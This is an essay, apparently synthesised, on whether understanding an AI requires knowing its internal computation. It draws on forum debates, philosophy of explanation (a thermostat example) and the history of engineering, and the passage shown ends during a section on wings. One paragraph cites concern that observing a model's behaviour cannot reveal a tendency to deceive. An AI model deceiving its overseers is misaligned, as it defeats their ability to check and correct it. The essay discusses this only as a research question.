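# Does Understanding a System Require Knowing Its Internal Computation?

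## What do people mean when they say nobody understands how an AI works?

The behaviour of modern AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude comes mostly from training on data, and only in small part from rules that a programmer wrote. Many of the people who build these systems say that nobody understands how they work. Jan Leike said so while he led the alignment team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and gave it as a reason not to rush the technology into use throughout the economy. MIT Technology Review's *Nobody knows how AI works* (2024) made the claim in its headline and warned that language models are too unpredictable to trust with credit card details. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that no AI company disputes the claim, though the companies say people can control or trust a technology without fully understanding it. Critics of the claim mostly argue that people understand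 very little of anything in the sense it requires, not that somebody has explained these systems.

Thane Ruthenis (2023) posted *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. Ruthenis granted that researchers know how training behaves and how they have structured the models, but wrote that they don't know which algorithms a trained model runs to turn an input into an output. Ruthenis suspected, without hard data, that the public thinks a programmer deliberately built and understands everything ChatGPT can do. The commenter 1a3orn replied that "understand" is a "suitcase word". If this counts as not understanding, 1a3orn argued, then people also don't understand the weather, other people's brains, probably the immune system, or the flow inside rocket exhaust or a turbofan, yet 1a3orn is still comfortable flying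 on a plane.

### What the builders know

A neural network, the kind of program at issue, is a long calculation in many similar layers. Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, describes it as a big stack of matrices, a matrix being a rectangular table of numbers. A computer turns the input text into a list of numbers $x$, and a typical layer then does something like this:

$$h = f(Wx + b)$$

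Here $W$ is a matrix, $b$ is another list of numbers, and $f$ is a simple fixed operation, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The result $h$ goes on to the next layer. (Language models also have layers that carry information from one word to another, but these too rely on multiplying by tables of numbers.) The entries of all the $W$s and $b$s are the network's parameters, or weights, and a large model has billions of them. One run of the whole calculation, from input to output, is called a forward pass. In a language model, the forward pass ends with a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

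Nobody types in the parameters. They start out random, and training sets them. Engineers feed the network a great deal of text, hide the next token each time, and measure with a number $L$, the loss, how badly the network predicted it. Calculus gives, for every parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the training program moves all of them a little that way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

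where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters at once and $\eta$ for the size of the step. This is gradient descent. Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, compares the parameters to knobs, like the one that sets the temperature of a shower, which training keeps turning until the predictions come out well. Further rounds of training, on example answers and on human feedback, turn the same knobs again so that the network answers questions instead of just continuing a text.

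The builders of an AI know a lot about it. They wrote the code and chose the data, they can state the training objective in a line, and they can print out every parameter. (With a closed model, Trott notes, only the company's staff can do that.) Gyges illustrates what they don't know with a poem about bees in trochaic hexameter, which a chatbot wrote on request. The training data contained poems and text about bees, so it isn't surprising that the chatbot can write something like this. But each word of the poem depends on the whole request, the words before it, a small random factor, and all the parameters. Nobody can work out from the training code which poem will come, or point to the parameters that produce the metre.

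Trott separates two gaps in this knowledge. The first is that language models appear to do things nobody explicitly trained them to do, such as keeping track of what a character in a story knows, and researchers have only hypotheses about which abilities next-word prediction should produce. The second is that researchers can't say how the weights produce a given behaviour without a separate investigation each time. Trott imagines someone who builds a machine of cogs and levers, adjusts it until it gives off the right patterns of exhaust fumes, and then discovers that it also drives, moving forward and backward in sensible response to its inputs. The builder can see every cog but still doesn't know which ones make it drive. Trott also mentions a reviewer who criticised one of Trott's manuscripts on the grounds that the field already knows, more or less, how these models work, though the two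 presumably agree about the matrices, the data and the training rule.

### What would count as an answer

1a3orn gives a fairly exact definition of the demanding sense of "understand", but thinks people rely on that sense too much. A model's forward pass can be drawn as a causal graph, with a node for every quantity in the calculation and an arrow wherever one quantity affects another. For a large model, this graph is enormous and very densely connected. Understanding the algorithm means turning it into an "abstract and sparsely connected causal graph with a handful of nodes", with labels a person can read, that lets you reason about what happens without going back to the dense one. A heating engineer's account of a thermostat has this form, because it leaves out the air molecules and describes a loop from room temperature to sensor, switch, boiler, and back to room temperature.

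1a3orn objects that many familiar things, especially chaotic ones, don't reduce to a small graph, yet people still predict and engineer them. Gyges suspects that advanced networks may not reduce to one either. If training has removed everything unnecessary from a system, the shortest correct explanation of what it does might be the entire system, in which case the small graph people ask for doesn't exist. This is a guess, and researchers can only settle it by looking for such a graph.

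In the same comment, 1a3orn also makes an argument about control. Nobody can predictably alter rocket exhaust once it has ignited, but engineers can alter the rocket so that the exhaust does what they want. Likewise, 1a3orn argues, people can't predictably edit a finished language model except by training it, but they can steer a model quite predictably while they train it. 1a3orn supports this with four predictions about future models.

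Steven Byrnes (2023) had used a simpler test three weeks earlier in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, and he brought it into the thread. He sorts engineered things by whether the question "why did it do that?" has a ready answer. It does for planes, bridges and the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system), but not for plant cultivars, most pharmaceutical drugs or trained models. If an aeroplane tends to pitch left in unusually low air pressure, its designers can probably find out why, maybe at once and certainly without decades of work. If a language model reliably outputs "apple" after a certain prompt, a satisfying explanation of why it didn't output "banana" might take decades. So might an explanation of the odd-coloured stalks on a cabbage bred to need less water. Some drugs work although nobody has found out why, even after extraordinary efforts.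 Byrnes thought it at least a little misleading to tell the public that "we have no idea" how any of these things work.

Byrnes's post also discusses the phrase "black box", which causes a lot of needless trouble. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, whose essay Byrnes was answering, call AIs white boxes because anyone who has the model can view and change every weight, which nobody can do with the neurons of a mouse, let alone a person. Ruthenis calls them black boxes because looking at the numbers reveals about as much as watching an encrypted computation without the key. Both claims are true, because a trained network isn't a black box in the strict sense of a system whose inputs and outputs are all that people can see, but it is one in the loose sense of a system whose parts are visible but unexplained. Byrnes would rather everyone dropped the terms and said what they meant.

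Ruthenis accepted Byrnes's grouping of AIs with cabbages and drugs but didn't find it comforting. The grouping should make people less confident in AI than they were when they took it for ordinary software, and the safety record of cabbages doesn't carry over to AI. Another commenter recalled that genetically engineered crops did frighten people because nobody understood their exact internal details, and that an appeal to thousands of years of plant breeding partly convinced the public. Byrnes answered that he had only meant ordinary breeding. Someone else pointed out that a drug's danger has an obvious limit, since it harms only people who take it, but that the danger from an AI smarter than people may have no such limit.

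Ruthenis made much the same reply to 1a3orn, arguing that many people feel at ease with AI because they think of it as "just software", and that they would hardly feel better on hearing that it is as chaotic as the weather and as moody as a human brain. This is a fair point about public opinion, but it doesn't address 1a3orn's main point. One reader of the exchange said that nobody in it disputed that AI is about as unpredictable as the weather, but that it is a stretch to summarize this as "we have no idea how the AI works".

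### Is the ignorance new?

The few claims that researchers have solved the problem have held up poorly. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in a briefing, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI models. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to a book that warns of AI catastrophe, describes the response. Neel Nanda, who runs a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of models, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the US Senate, admitted when pressed that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement, called it "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread it.

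Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that the lack of understanding of how AI works is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He contrasts AI with ordinary software, such as a food delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it uses one word rather than another.

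This is right as a comparison with software, but it looks too strong as a statement about the history of technology, at least by Byrnes's test. Drugs and crops are technology, and people have made and sold both for a very long time without being able to say why they do what they do. Amodei himself likens training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, and in a footnote he lists economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain among the many things that people understand in principle but not in detail. AI may well be new in other ways. It's strange that a machine engineers built from plain arithmetic should be as hard to explain as an organism, and Amodei expects such machines to become central to the economy and to act with a great deal of autonomy.

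### Three standards

The argument is hard to follow because its participants use the word "understand" for three different abilities.

On the mechanistic standard, you understand a system if you can say which parts and steps produce its behaviour. Ruthenis and Byrnes find this kind of understanding missing. Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, meets a very strict version of the standard. According to If Anyone Builds It, its engineers could have told you exactly what every number in the program meant, and with some confidence how the program would behave if you changed one. 1a3orn's standard, a small graph, is less strict because the graph can leave out most of the detail. Both versions require a useful level of description. If someone asks how a car's differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds, a description of the gears helps and a lecture on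 quantum fields doesn't, even if it is true. A printout of every multiplication in a forward pass is unhelpful for the same reason, although it is true and complete. People who want a mechanism want the internal computation, described in terms of what each step does. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding always requires this kind of account.

On the predictive standard, you understand a system if you can reliably say what it will do. This is the sense in which 1a3orn says that people "basically understand weather", and most drivers understand their cars only in this sense. With AI, people want to be able to say in advance how a model will behave on inputs that no one has tried, including out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in its training or testing. Nobody would call it understanding just to run the network and see what comes out, though this technically meets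 the standard. Anyone who has the weights can do it, and with the random factor fixed they will get essentially the same output the next time.

On the safe-intervention standard, you understand a system if you can change or use it and know which harms will not follow. A doctor can meet this standard with a drug whose mechanism is unknown, if trials have shown what it does to patients and at what dose. The standard is easier to meet than prediction in one way, because you only need to know some things the system won't do. But it is harder to meet than the kind of control that 1a3orn describes, because a company may be able to train a behaviour into a model dependably without knowing what else the training changed. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, has something close to this standard in mind in VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, where he calls interpretability (research that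 tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal states) "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. For example, filters that check a model's answers work without anyone examining the model's internal states. He says that people don't demand full transparency of most technologies, and that what matters is whether a system performs reliably under real conditions.

Ruthenis and 1a3orn can therefore both be right. 1a3orn doesn't deny Ruthenis's claim that trained models fail the mechanistic standard, but says that the weather fails it too and still does well enough on the predictive one. The disagreement is over whether failing the mechanistic standard makes a model fail the other two as well. Amodei thinks it does. He argues that because researchers don't understand a model's internal mechanisms, they can't "meaningfully predict" harmful behaviour, and so they struggle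 to rule it out. 1a3orn and Kapoor think researchers can get around this without explaining the forward pass, by studying how models generalise from their training data or by putting checks around them.

Amodei's case is strongest for deception, because watching what a system does is a poor test of whether it tends to deceive. He compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Rocket exhaust and the weather don't raise this worry, but other people do, and they are also on 1a3orn's list. A commenter in the LessWrong thread answered that we at least know human brains have preferences that are mostly not too crazy and capabilities that aren't superhuman. The same commenter was more worried about the immune system, saying that people mostly intervene in it only as far as they understand it, and that where they go further, "we may be in trouble".

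## What counts as understanding a system?

Philosophers were arguing about whether understanding a system requires knowing its mechanism long before anyone trained a large neural network, and they still disagree. A thermostat is a convenient test case for their answers. Suppose a living-room thermostat is set to 20 °C, and the room has stayed close to that temperature all winter. Then someone puts a lamp on the shelf just below the thermostat. The lamp warms the thermostat's sensor by 3 °C but hardly warms the rest of the room, which cools until it settles near 17 °C.

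Past records do not foresee this. A notebook of dial settings and room temperatures shows the two matching every day, in frost and in mild weather, so the best forecast anyone can draw from it is 20. Someone who knows a little about the inside of the device does better. The sensor responds to the temperature where it sits, the device compares that reading with the dial, and a switch runs the boiler while the reading is too low. If $D$ is the dial setting, $T$ the room temperature and $\ell$ the extra warmth at the sensor, the boiler runs whenever

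$$T + \ell < D$$

and the room therefore settles near $T = D - \ell$, which here is 20 − 3 = 17. (This assumes that the weather is cold enough for the house to need heating, and that the boiler can keep up.) In many older thermostats the sensor is a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, because one metal expands more than the other. A metallurgist could talk about those alloys for hours, and the forecast would still be 17.

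### Knowing the cause

On the least demanding account, you understand why something happened if you know its cause. Hannon's *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding* traces this view to Aristotle and gives an example: you understand why your eyes are watering if you know that chopping onions is the cause. On this account, anyone who knows that the lamp made the living room cold understands why it is cold, even if they don't know what is inside the box on the wall.

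To understand why something happened, you need a belief about its cause that is true, and not just by luck. *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (Grimm 2006) illustrates this with two examples. In the first, you find your refrigerator dark and warm, notice that it's unplugged, and think you understand why it stopped. But if a short circuit stopped it and someone then pulled the plug for fear of fire, you don't understand, even though you feel that you do. In the second, a blacksmith likes to heat his anvil until a chestnut on it bursts, touching the nut with his hammer at the same moment. One day he leaves the anvil cold, and the hammer really does shatter the nut. Becky, a visitor, concludes that the hammer did it. She is right, but on almost any other day she would have been wrong, and Grimm says she doesn't understand why the nut shattered. Neither example suggests that Becky also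 needs a theory of how chestnut shells break.

Bradford Skow thinks that understanding does require something like this. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes, someone knows that a piece of litmus paper turned red because it went into acid, but has no idea how acid turns the paper red. Skow says this person knows why the paper turned red but doesn't understand why. Grimm has replied that such a requirement would rule out most everyday understanding, including in the onion example, since you can know that the onions were the cause without knowing anything about how. Paulina Sliwa takes a middle position, that people do understand in such cases, though perhaps not very much.

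Baumberger (2011), in *Types of understanding*, sides with Skow but gives a more usable test. Suppose a climate scientist you have good reason to trust tells you that greenhouse gases are the main cause of global warming. You now know why the world has warmed, but Baumberger says you don't yet understand why, because you can't explain how the warming depends on the gases or work out how the temperature would have changed if their concentration had risen more or less than it did. A friend who has only heard "it's the lamp" is in the same position. The friend can't say what would happen with a stronger lamp that warms the sensor by 5 °C, while anyone who has the loop in mind will answer 15 °C.

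Baumberger insists that even minimal understanding requires some of this ability, but the dispute is partly about where to set the threshold for understanding. *Explicating objectual understanding* (2019) treats understanding as a matter of degree that depends on how well someone can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how good their reasons are for accepting it. How much is enough depends on the context, so the friend knows enough to move the lamp but not to install thermostats.

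Requiring an explanation of how a system works also raises the question of where to stop. Acid changes a dye molecule, the changed molecule absorbs different light, and each of these steps has a further explanation. Nobody would understand anything if understanding required every further explanation.

In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) ties understanding to explanation. On what he calls the simple view, you understand a phenomenon if you grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. Carl Hempel thought an explanation was an argument that derives the event from laws and initial conditions. Wesley Salmon at one time thought it was a table of statistics, and on other theories it can be a diagram of causes. The simple view is compatible with all of these theories, so it doesn't by itself require a description of a system's parts. But it does require grasping how the explanation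 works. Strevens says that someone who has it on good authority that Newton's laws entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but doesn't see how, doesn't understand Kepler's laws.

He also separates understanding a theory from understanding the world. Historians of chemistry understand phlogiston theory, an abandoned account of burning, because they can use it to produce the explanations its supporters would have given. Those supporters did not understand burning, because their explanations were wrong.

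Peter Lipton thought that people can sometimes understand without an explanation, and his best example is an argument of Galileo's. If heavier things fell faster, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. The contradiction seems to show why weight makes no difference to how fast things fall, without describing how gravity works. Strevens replies that the argument relies on an intuition that a bit of rope doesn't affect how things fall. If that intuition is part of the true physical explanation, the listener has grasped some of the explanation after all, and otherwise has only a pleasant sense of illumination.

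### Parts and activities

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) takes its examples from molecular biology and neurobiology, where a satisfactory explanation often has to describe a mechanism as well as identify a cause. It defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. At a synapse, for instance, one nerve cell releases molecules that drift across a small gap, bind to receptors on the next cell and change its voltage. In a diagram of the process such as A → B → C, every arrow has to stand for something that one of the parts does, and the explanation is incomplete if nobody can say what an arrow stands for.

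This account works well for the thermostat. Warm air heats the strip, which bends and opens a contact. The boiler then stops, the room cools, and the strip straightens again. The lamp affects the first step, and anyone can trace its effect through the rest of the loop.

Machamer and colleagues call an incomplete account of this kind a sketch, and they call the parts that nobody can yet fill in black boxes. Their main case is the history of how cells make proteins, which are long chains of amino acids in a definite order. In 1953, the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of the process that included a source of energy and a place where it happens, but not what puts the amino acids in order. In 1954, James Watson proposed an explanation adapted from the physicist George Gamow. He suggested that RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, has holes of different shapes, and that each amino acid drops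 into the hole that fits it. This mechanism was perfectly intelligible but wrong. Most of a cell's RNA turned out to be very similar from one species to another, so its holes couldn't account for such different proteins. Researchers eventually found that a separate messenger molecule carries the order, and that weak chemical bonds, rather than holes, put each amino acid in its place.

The episode shows that an account of a mechanism's parts can make a process easy to follow without being true. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver later proposed a test for whether something belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part should change the behaviour of the whole, and setting the whole going should change the part. The metal strip passes because holding it still upsets the heating, and turning the heating up makes it bend. The colour of the plastic cover fails because changing it does not affect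 the heating.

Machamer and colleagues say that explanations in each field "bottom out" at a lowest level of parts and activities that its members accept as unproblematic. Molecular biologists stop at molecules, ions and the bonds between them, and rarely go down to quantum physics, though a field can change its lowest level if a problem requires it. So even the mechanists, who want more detail than anyone else discussed here, don't want all of it. They also don't claim that all scientists look for mechanisms, or that all explanations describe one.

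### What would have happened otherwise

James Woodward's widely cited *Making Things Happen* (2003) puts interventions at the centre of explanation. For Woodward, an explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different. The relation between two quantities therefore has to hold when somebody changes one of them, and a past correlation isn't enough. Ideally, the intervention changes one quantity and can affect the other only through that change. The lamp comes close to this ideal because it warms the sensor without directly affecting the weather, the walls or the boiler.

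We can answer many of Woodward's questions with the equation $T = D - \ell$. With the lamp on and the dial at 22, the room settles near 19. If the dial is at 20 and a draught cools the sensor by 2 °C instead, then $\ell$ is −2 and the room climbs to 22. Woodward's account doesn't require opening the thermostat to get the equation. Someone could hold a lamp, a warm hand and a bag of ice near it, write down the room's temperature each time, and arrive at the same formula, which is enough to explain why the room is at 17.

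Knowing the parts still helps, because it suggests interventions that nobody has tried. The patient experimenter can't predict what would happen if the contact stuck or a wire came loose, because none of their experiments involved contacts or wires. This knowledge also matters for the safe-intervention standard. Someone who has watched the room only since the lamp arrived might decide that the dial reads three degrees too high and turn it up to 23. The room goes back to 20, but when somebody switches off the lamp at bedtime, the bedrooms start to heat up towards 23.

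Grimm suggests, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people who understand a system have something like a map of what depends on what, and can work out how a change in one part affects the others. This sort of grasp lets a car mechanic make sense of an engine he has never seen before. Kareem Khalifa agrees that understanding involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial", since scientists already use them whenever they test one explanation against another.

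Everyone in this debate has reason to distrust the feeling of understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are quite wrong. Asking them what would happen if one part were different should show them their mistake fairly quickly.

### Reasoning without the arithmetic

Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks judge understanding by what scientists can do with a theory in their heads. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of de Regt's later book, the criterion is that a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they "can recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as many tiny moving particles can see at once, without using any numbers, that heating it in a closed tin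 will raise the pressure, because the particles will hit the walls harder and more often.

The same kind of reasoning applies to the living room. The lamp warms the sensor, so the heating shuts off early and the room ends up colder than the dial setting. A simulation of every atom in the house, if anyone could run it, would also give 17 °C. But whoever ran it would learn only the temperature and would have to run it again for each new question.

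This criterion applies to theories, and de Regt adds a second one for phenomena. Scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and doesn't contradict itself. A mechanism can make a theory intelligible, but so can a picture, a unifying principle or familiarity. According to the review, de Regt uses nearly three centuries of physics to show that each of several such aids helped in some periods and not in others. He therefore requires neither a mechanism nor truth. In *Scientific understanding*, he describes understanding as the skill of using a theory to predict what a system will do.

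The reviewer's most serious complaint is that this is too permissive. A just-so story can be consistent, easy to reason with and compatible with what people have seen. Suppose someone explains the cold living room by saying that the thermostat has worn out and now reads three degrees too high. This explanation passes until somebody switches off the lamp. The reviewer also raises the flagpole puzzle. You can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the position of the sun, but hardly anyone thinks that the shadow explains the height. De Regt accepts that in some contexts it does. Woodward's account gives a more natural answer, because you can lengthen the shadow by waiting for the sun to sink, without changing the pole's height.

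Strevens thinks the criterion is also too strict if it requires people to construct explanations themselves. Many people can follow the explanation of how the moon's gravity produces the tides but could never have come up with it. Strevens is surely right that they understand the tides.

### Being right about what will happen

The predictive standard requires reliable forecasts but no theory. Stephen Toulmin discussed the classic case against it in *Foresight and Understanding* (1961). Babylonian astronomers used centuries of records of the sky to work out arithmetical rules that let them forecast new moons and lunar eclipses. The rules did not explain what the moon is or why it moves. Greek thinkers in Ionia had many ideas about what the sun and moon are made of, but could forecast very little with them. Toulmin concluded that the Babylonians could forecast what would happen in the sky without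 understanding it.

The Babylonians were in much the same position as the owner of the notebook, except that they were studying the moon, which nobody could interfere with. Rules taken from past records can work for a very long time when the system goes on as before and people can't interfere with it. They are a much worse guide to a thermostat, a patient or an economy, where people want to know what will happen if they do something new.

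A storm often follows a drop in a barometer's reading, so the barometer is a good predictor, but it doesn't cause the storm. A fall in air pressure moves the needle and also accompanies the weather that brings the storm, so the storm arrives even if you hold the needle still. This was a difficulty for Hempel's theory of explanation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration of the theory, you explain why a metal bar rusted by deriving the rust from the damp air, the bar's composition and a law that connects them. You can also derive a storm from a falling barometer and the regularity that storms follow falling barometers, but that doesn't explain the storm.

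Correctly predicting one event is no better a sign of understanding. Strevens discusses Lipton's case of two boxers, Malloy and Wilson. Malloy is much the better fighter, but he has agreed to go down in the tenth round. In the fifth, Wilson knocks him out with a lucky uppercut. A spectator who knew about the deal predicted the winner correctly. Lipton thought the spectator understood why Wilson won, but Strevens disagrees, because the deal had nothing to do with the punch.

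All of these predictors would fail if somebody changed the right thing. An oracle that correctly answered every question about what will happen, including questions about things nobody has tried, would never fail. It would answer 17 when asked about the lamp, and it could even answer Woodward's questions, one at a time. On most of the accounts above, a person who consulted it still wouldn't understand the thermostat, because they would have no explanation to grasp and couldn't work out any consequence without asking the oracle again.

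They could still use the oracle to gain understanding. If they ask about lamps that warm the sensor by 1, 2, 3 and 4 degrees, the answers are 19, 18, 17 and 16, and most people will spot the rule. They will then have learned how the room's temperature depends on the sensor without opening anything. In practice, though, the oracle answers only the questions people put to it, and someone who doesn't know there is a sensor may never think to ask about lamps. Whether people may rely on the oracle despite its opacity is a separate question. Reliabilists would have no objection, because they hold that beliefs from a dependable source can be justified even if nobody can say how the source works.

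Prediction is still good evidence of understanding. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* suggests that, other things being equal, people understand a phenomenon better when they can predict it more precisely and in a wider range of circumstances. Other things aren't always equal, so the paper treats prediction as one criterion of understanding among others. This seems about right. The notebook, the Babylonian rules and the barometer all predict well over a narrow range, and the oracle's range is unlimited but its answers contain no reasons.

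### Models that get things wrong

If understanding requires a correct account of the mechanism, many of scientists' best models don't provide it, because they are false. The ideal gas law treats a gas as if its molecules exerted no forces on each other at a distance, though real molecules do. Catherine Elgin argues from cases like this that understanding doesn't have to be entirely true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* quotes two of her other examples. A seven-year-old who thinks that people descended from apes is not strictly right, since people and the other great apes share an ancestor that wasn't itself strictly an ape. But the child understands human evolution better than someone who thinks it never happened. Copernicus said that the earth moves round the sun in a circle, and Kepler improved on this with an ellipse. Copernicus was wrong about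 something central to his theory, but he understood the planets better than the astronomers before him.

Elgin compares a model to a paint sample in a hardware shop. The sample can show you what the colour is like even if it differs slightly from the paint in the tin. In the same way, she says, the ideal gas law exemplifies some features of real gases and misrepresents others.

Duncan Pritchard accepts the examples but doubts that they involve false beliefs. A scientist who uses the ideal gas law knows that it describes no actual gas, and treats it as a useful fiction. If she took it literally, she would understand gases less well. This objection works for the scientist, but less well for Copernicus or the child, who presumably believed what they said.

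Strevens has a different reply, which is more helpful for the question of mechanism. He thinks the proper way to read an idealised model is as a true claim about what matters. When a physicist sets the long-range forces to zero to explain why pressure rises as volume shrinks, she is in effect claiming that those forces make no difference to that behaviour. The claim is true, so the explanation is correct. When an economist assumes that people are perfectly rational, the model is correct only if their irrationality makes no difference to the result, and Strevens adds that this is often far from obvious.

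The thermostat equation is false in the same way. It gives the whole room one temperature, although the air is cooler by the window than by the radiator, and it treats the switch as instantaneous. Neither error affects the explanation of why the room settles near 17 rather than 20, but leaving out the lamp would ruin it. Both errors might matter if you asked why the chair by the window is so uncomfortable. On Strevens's reading, a mechanistic account can omit or distort a great deal as long as it gets right whatever makes a difference to the behaviour in question. Elgin would probably say that even this requires too much truth, but both would agree that a complete description of the inside is unnecessary.

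### Which mechanism?

Most people who use a thermostat know what it is for but not how it works. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld call this functional understanding, which concerns purposes and goals, and distinguish it from mechanistic understanding, which concerns parts and the processes that connect them. They argue that the two are at least about different things and, more tentatively, that they may involve different relations between mind and world. Neither is simply a poor version of the other. Someone could know every part of a thermostat without knowing that it is meant to keep a room warm.

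Functional understanding gives good predictions as long as a device does its job. The thermostat's purpose is to keep the room at the temperature on the dial, so you expect 20 °C, and on most days you are right. When the lamp is on, you are wrong by three degrees. You could correct the prediction by describing the function as keeping the *sensor* at 20 °C, but that is not the thermostat's purpose. To know that it regulates the sensor's temperature, you need to know something about how it works, or at least to have experimented with it.

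In *Vision* (1982), the vision researcher David Marr gave the best-known scheme for sorting such descriptions. He said that understanding a system that processes information requires describing it at three levels. The first is the task, meaning what the system works out and why that is the right thing to work out. The second is the algorithm, meaning the steps from input to output and how the system represents information along the way. The third is the physical realisation of those steps. Marr's example was a cash register, whose task is addition. It can add decimal digits and carry from one column to the next, or use a quite different procedure, and either procedure can run on cogs or electronics.

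The levels are partly independent, as a comparison of the old wall thermostat with two other devices shows. The first is a digital thermostat in the same place. The second is a controller that measures the outdoor temperature instead of the room temperature and runs the boiler for as long as the house usually needs in such weather.

| Device | Task | Algorithm | Physical realisation | Room with the lamp on |
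|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old thermostat | Keep the room at 20 °C | Compare the sensor with the dial and switch the boiler | Metal strip and contact | About 17 °C |
| Digital thermostat | Keep the room at 20 °C | Compare the sensor with the dial and switch the boiler | Electronic sensor and chip | About 17 °C |
| Outdoor controller | Keep the room at 20 °C | Set the boiler's running time from the outdoor temperature | Electronic sensor and chip | About 20 °C |

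The lamp affects both thermostats in the same way, even though they have hardly any parts in common. It has no effect on the outdoor controller, which might use the same chip as the digital thermostat. If a window is open, the thermostats will run the boiler for longer, while the controller will let the room go cold. All three devices have the same task, so neither the task nor the parts will tell you how the lamp affects a device. You have to know the algorithm.

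This is why the claim to know "the mechanism" of a system is ambiguous. An engineer who claims to know the thermostat's mechanism could mean the loop of sensor, comparison and switch, or the way the two metals expand. The small labelled graph that 1a3orn asks for would describe a neural network at the level of the algorithm, and so would an account of its internal computation. A list of the network's weights, or of the voltages in the chips that run it, gives a different kind of detail and may not make the algorithm any clearer.

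No single level of explanation suits every question. If the thermostat has drifted over ten winters, so that the room now settles at 19 °C even with no lamp near the thermostat, its task doesn't explain the change, and neither does its algorithm, which is still the same. The cause may well be that years of bending have altered the metal strip, and explaining that requires metallurgy.

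## How well do engineers understand the machines they build?

Between them, the people who make thermostats can explain the control loop, the metal strip and the drift over ten winters. Amodei's claim that the lack of understanding of AI is "essentially unprecedented" suggests that people have usually understood the technology they build this well. They have understood much of it, but engineers have also built useful machines long before anyone had a theory of them. At least one electronic circuit was produced by a process so similar to training that its maker had to study it afterwards, much as a biologist studies an animal.

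### Steam without a theory of heat

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built the first commercially successful piston engine, which pumped water out of coal mines. Steam from a boiler filled the cylinder below the piston, and a jet of cold water condensed the steam. This left a partial vacuum, so atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, and a beam turned that motion into an upward pull on the pump rod. An educated person in 1712 could follow this, because experimenters had shown in the previous century that air has weight and presses on things.

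Nobody had a good theory of heat, though. Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, took the first big step towards one in 1824, when he asked how much work an engine could possibly get out of a given amount of heat. He argued that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works. In modern terms, the largest fraction of the heat that any engine can turn into work is

$$\eta_{\max} = 1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

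where $T_h$ and $T_c$ are the hot and cold temperatures, counted from absolute zero. Newcomen's steam was at about 100 °C (373 K). If the cooling water was at 20 °C (293 K), the limit was about 21 per cent, while the early engines managed something like half of one per cent. Before Carnot, nobody could have said whether that was poor or nearly perfect. Carnot himself still thought of heat as a fluid that drives an engine by flowing from hot to cold, as falling water drives a mill. Rudolf Clausius and others corrected this around 1850.

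Engineers improved the steam engine a great deal in the meantime. James Watt saw that it wasted steam reheating the cylinder after each jet of cold water, and in 1769 he patented an engine that condensed the steam in a separate vessel. John Smeaton built a small experimental engine and changed one thing at a time to see how much work he could get from the same amount of coal. He learned what would happen if a setting were different, which is the kind of knowledge Woodward asks for.

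Steam engineers were much worse at ruling out harm. High-pressure boilers kept exploding on American steamboats, and one popular theory was that overheated metal released hydrogen from the water, which then exploded. In the 1830s, the US government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate, and its experiments counted against the theory.

The steam engine is a weaker precedent for AI than people sometimes suggest. Newcomen couldn't have explained why his engine used so much coal in terms a modern physicist would accept, but he could point to the part that did each job because he had chosen the parts for those jobs.

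### Wings and turbulence

The flow inside a turbofan was on 1a3orn's list of things that nobody understands in the demanding sense. Engineers do understand a lot about how air behaves around engines and wings. A wing pushes air down and the air pushes the wing up, which is the same thing as saying that the pressure is lower above the wing than below it. For a wing of area $S$ moving at speed $v$ through air of density $\rho$, the lift is

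$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho v^2 S\, C_L$$

where $C_L$ is a number that depends mainly on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. People can use this formula without being able to calculate $C_L$, because they can measure it. In 1901, after their gliders had produced much less lift than published tables led them to expect, the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel and tested up to 200 small model wings. They flew in 1903 without using the mathematical theory of lift, which was only then taking shape in Germany and Russia.

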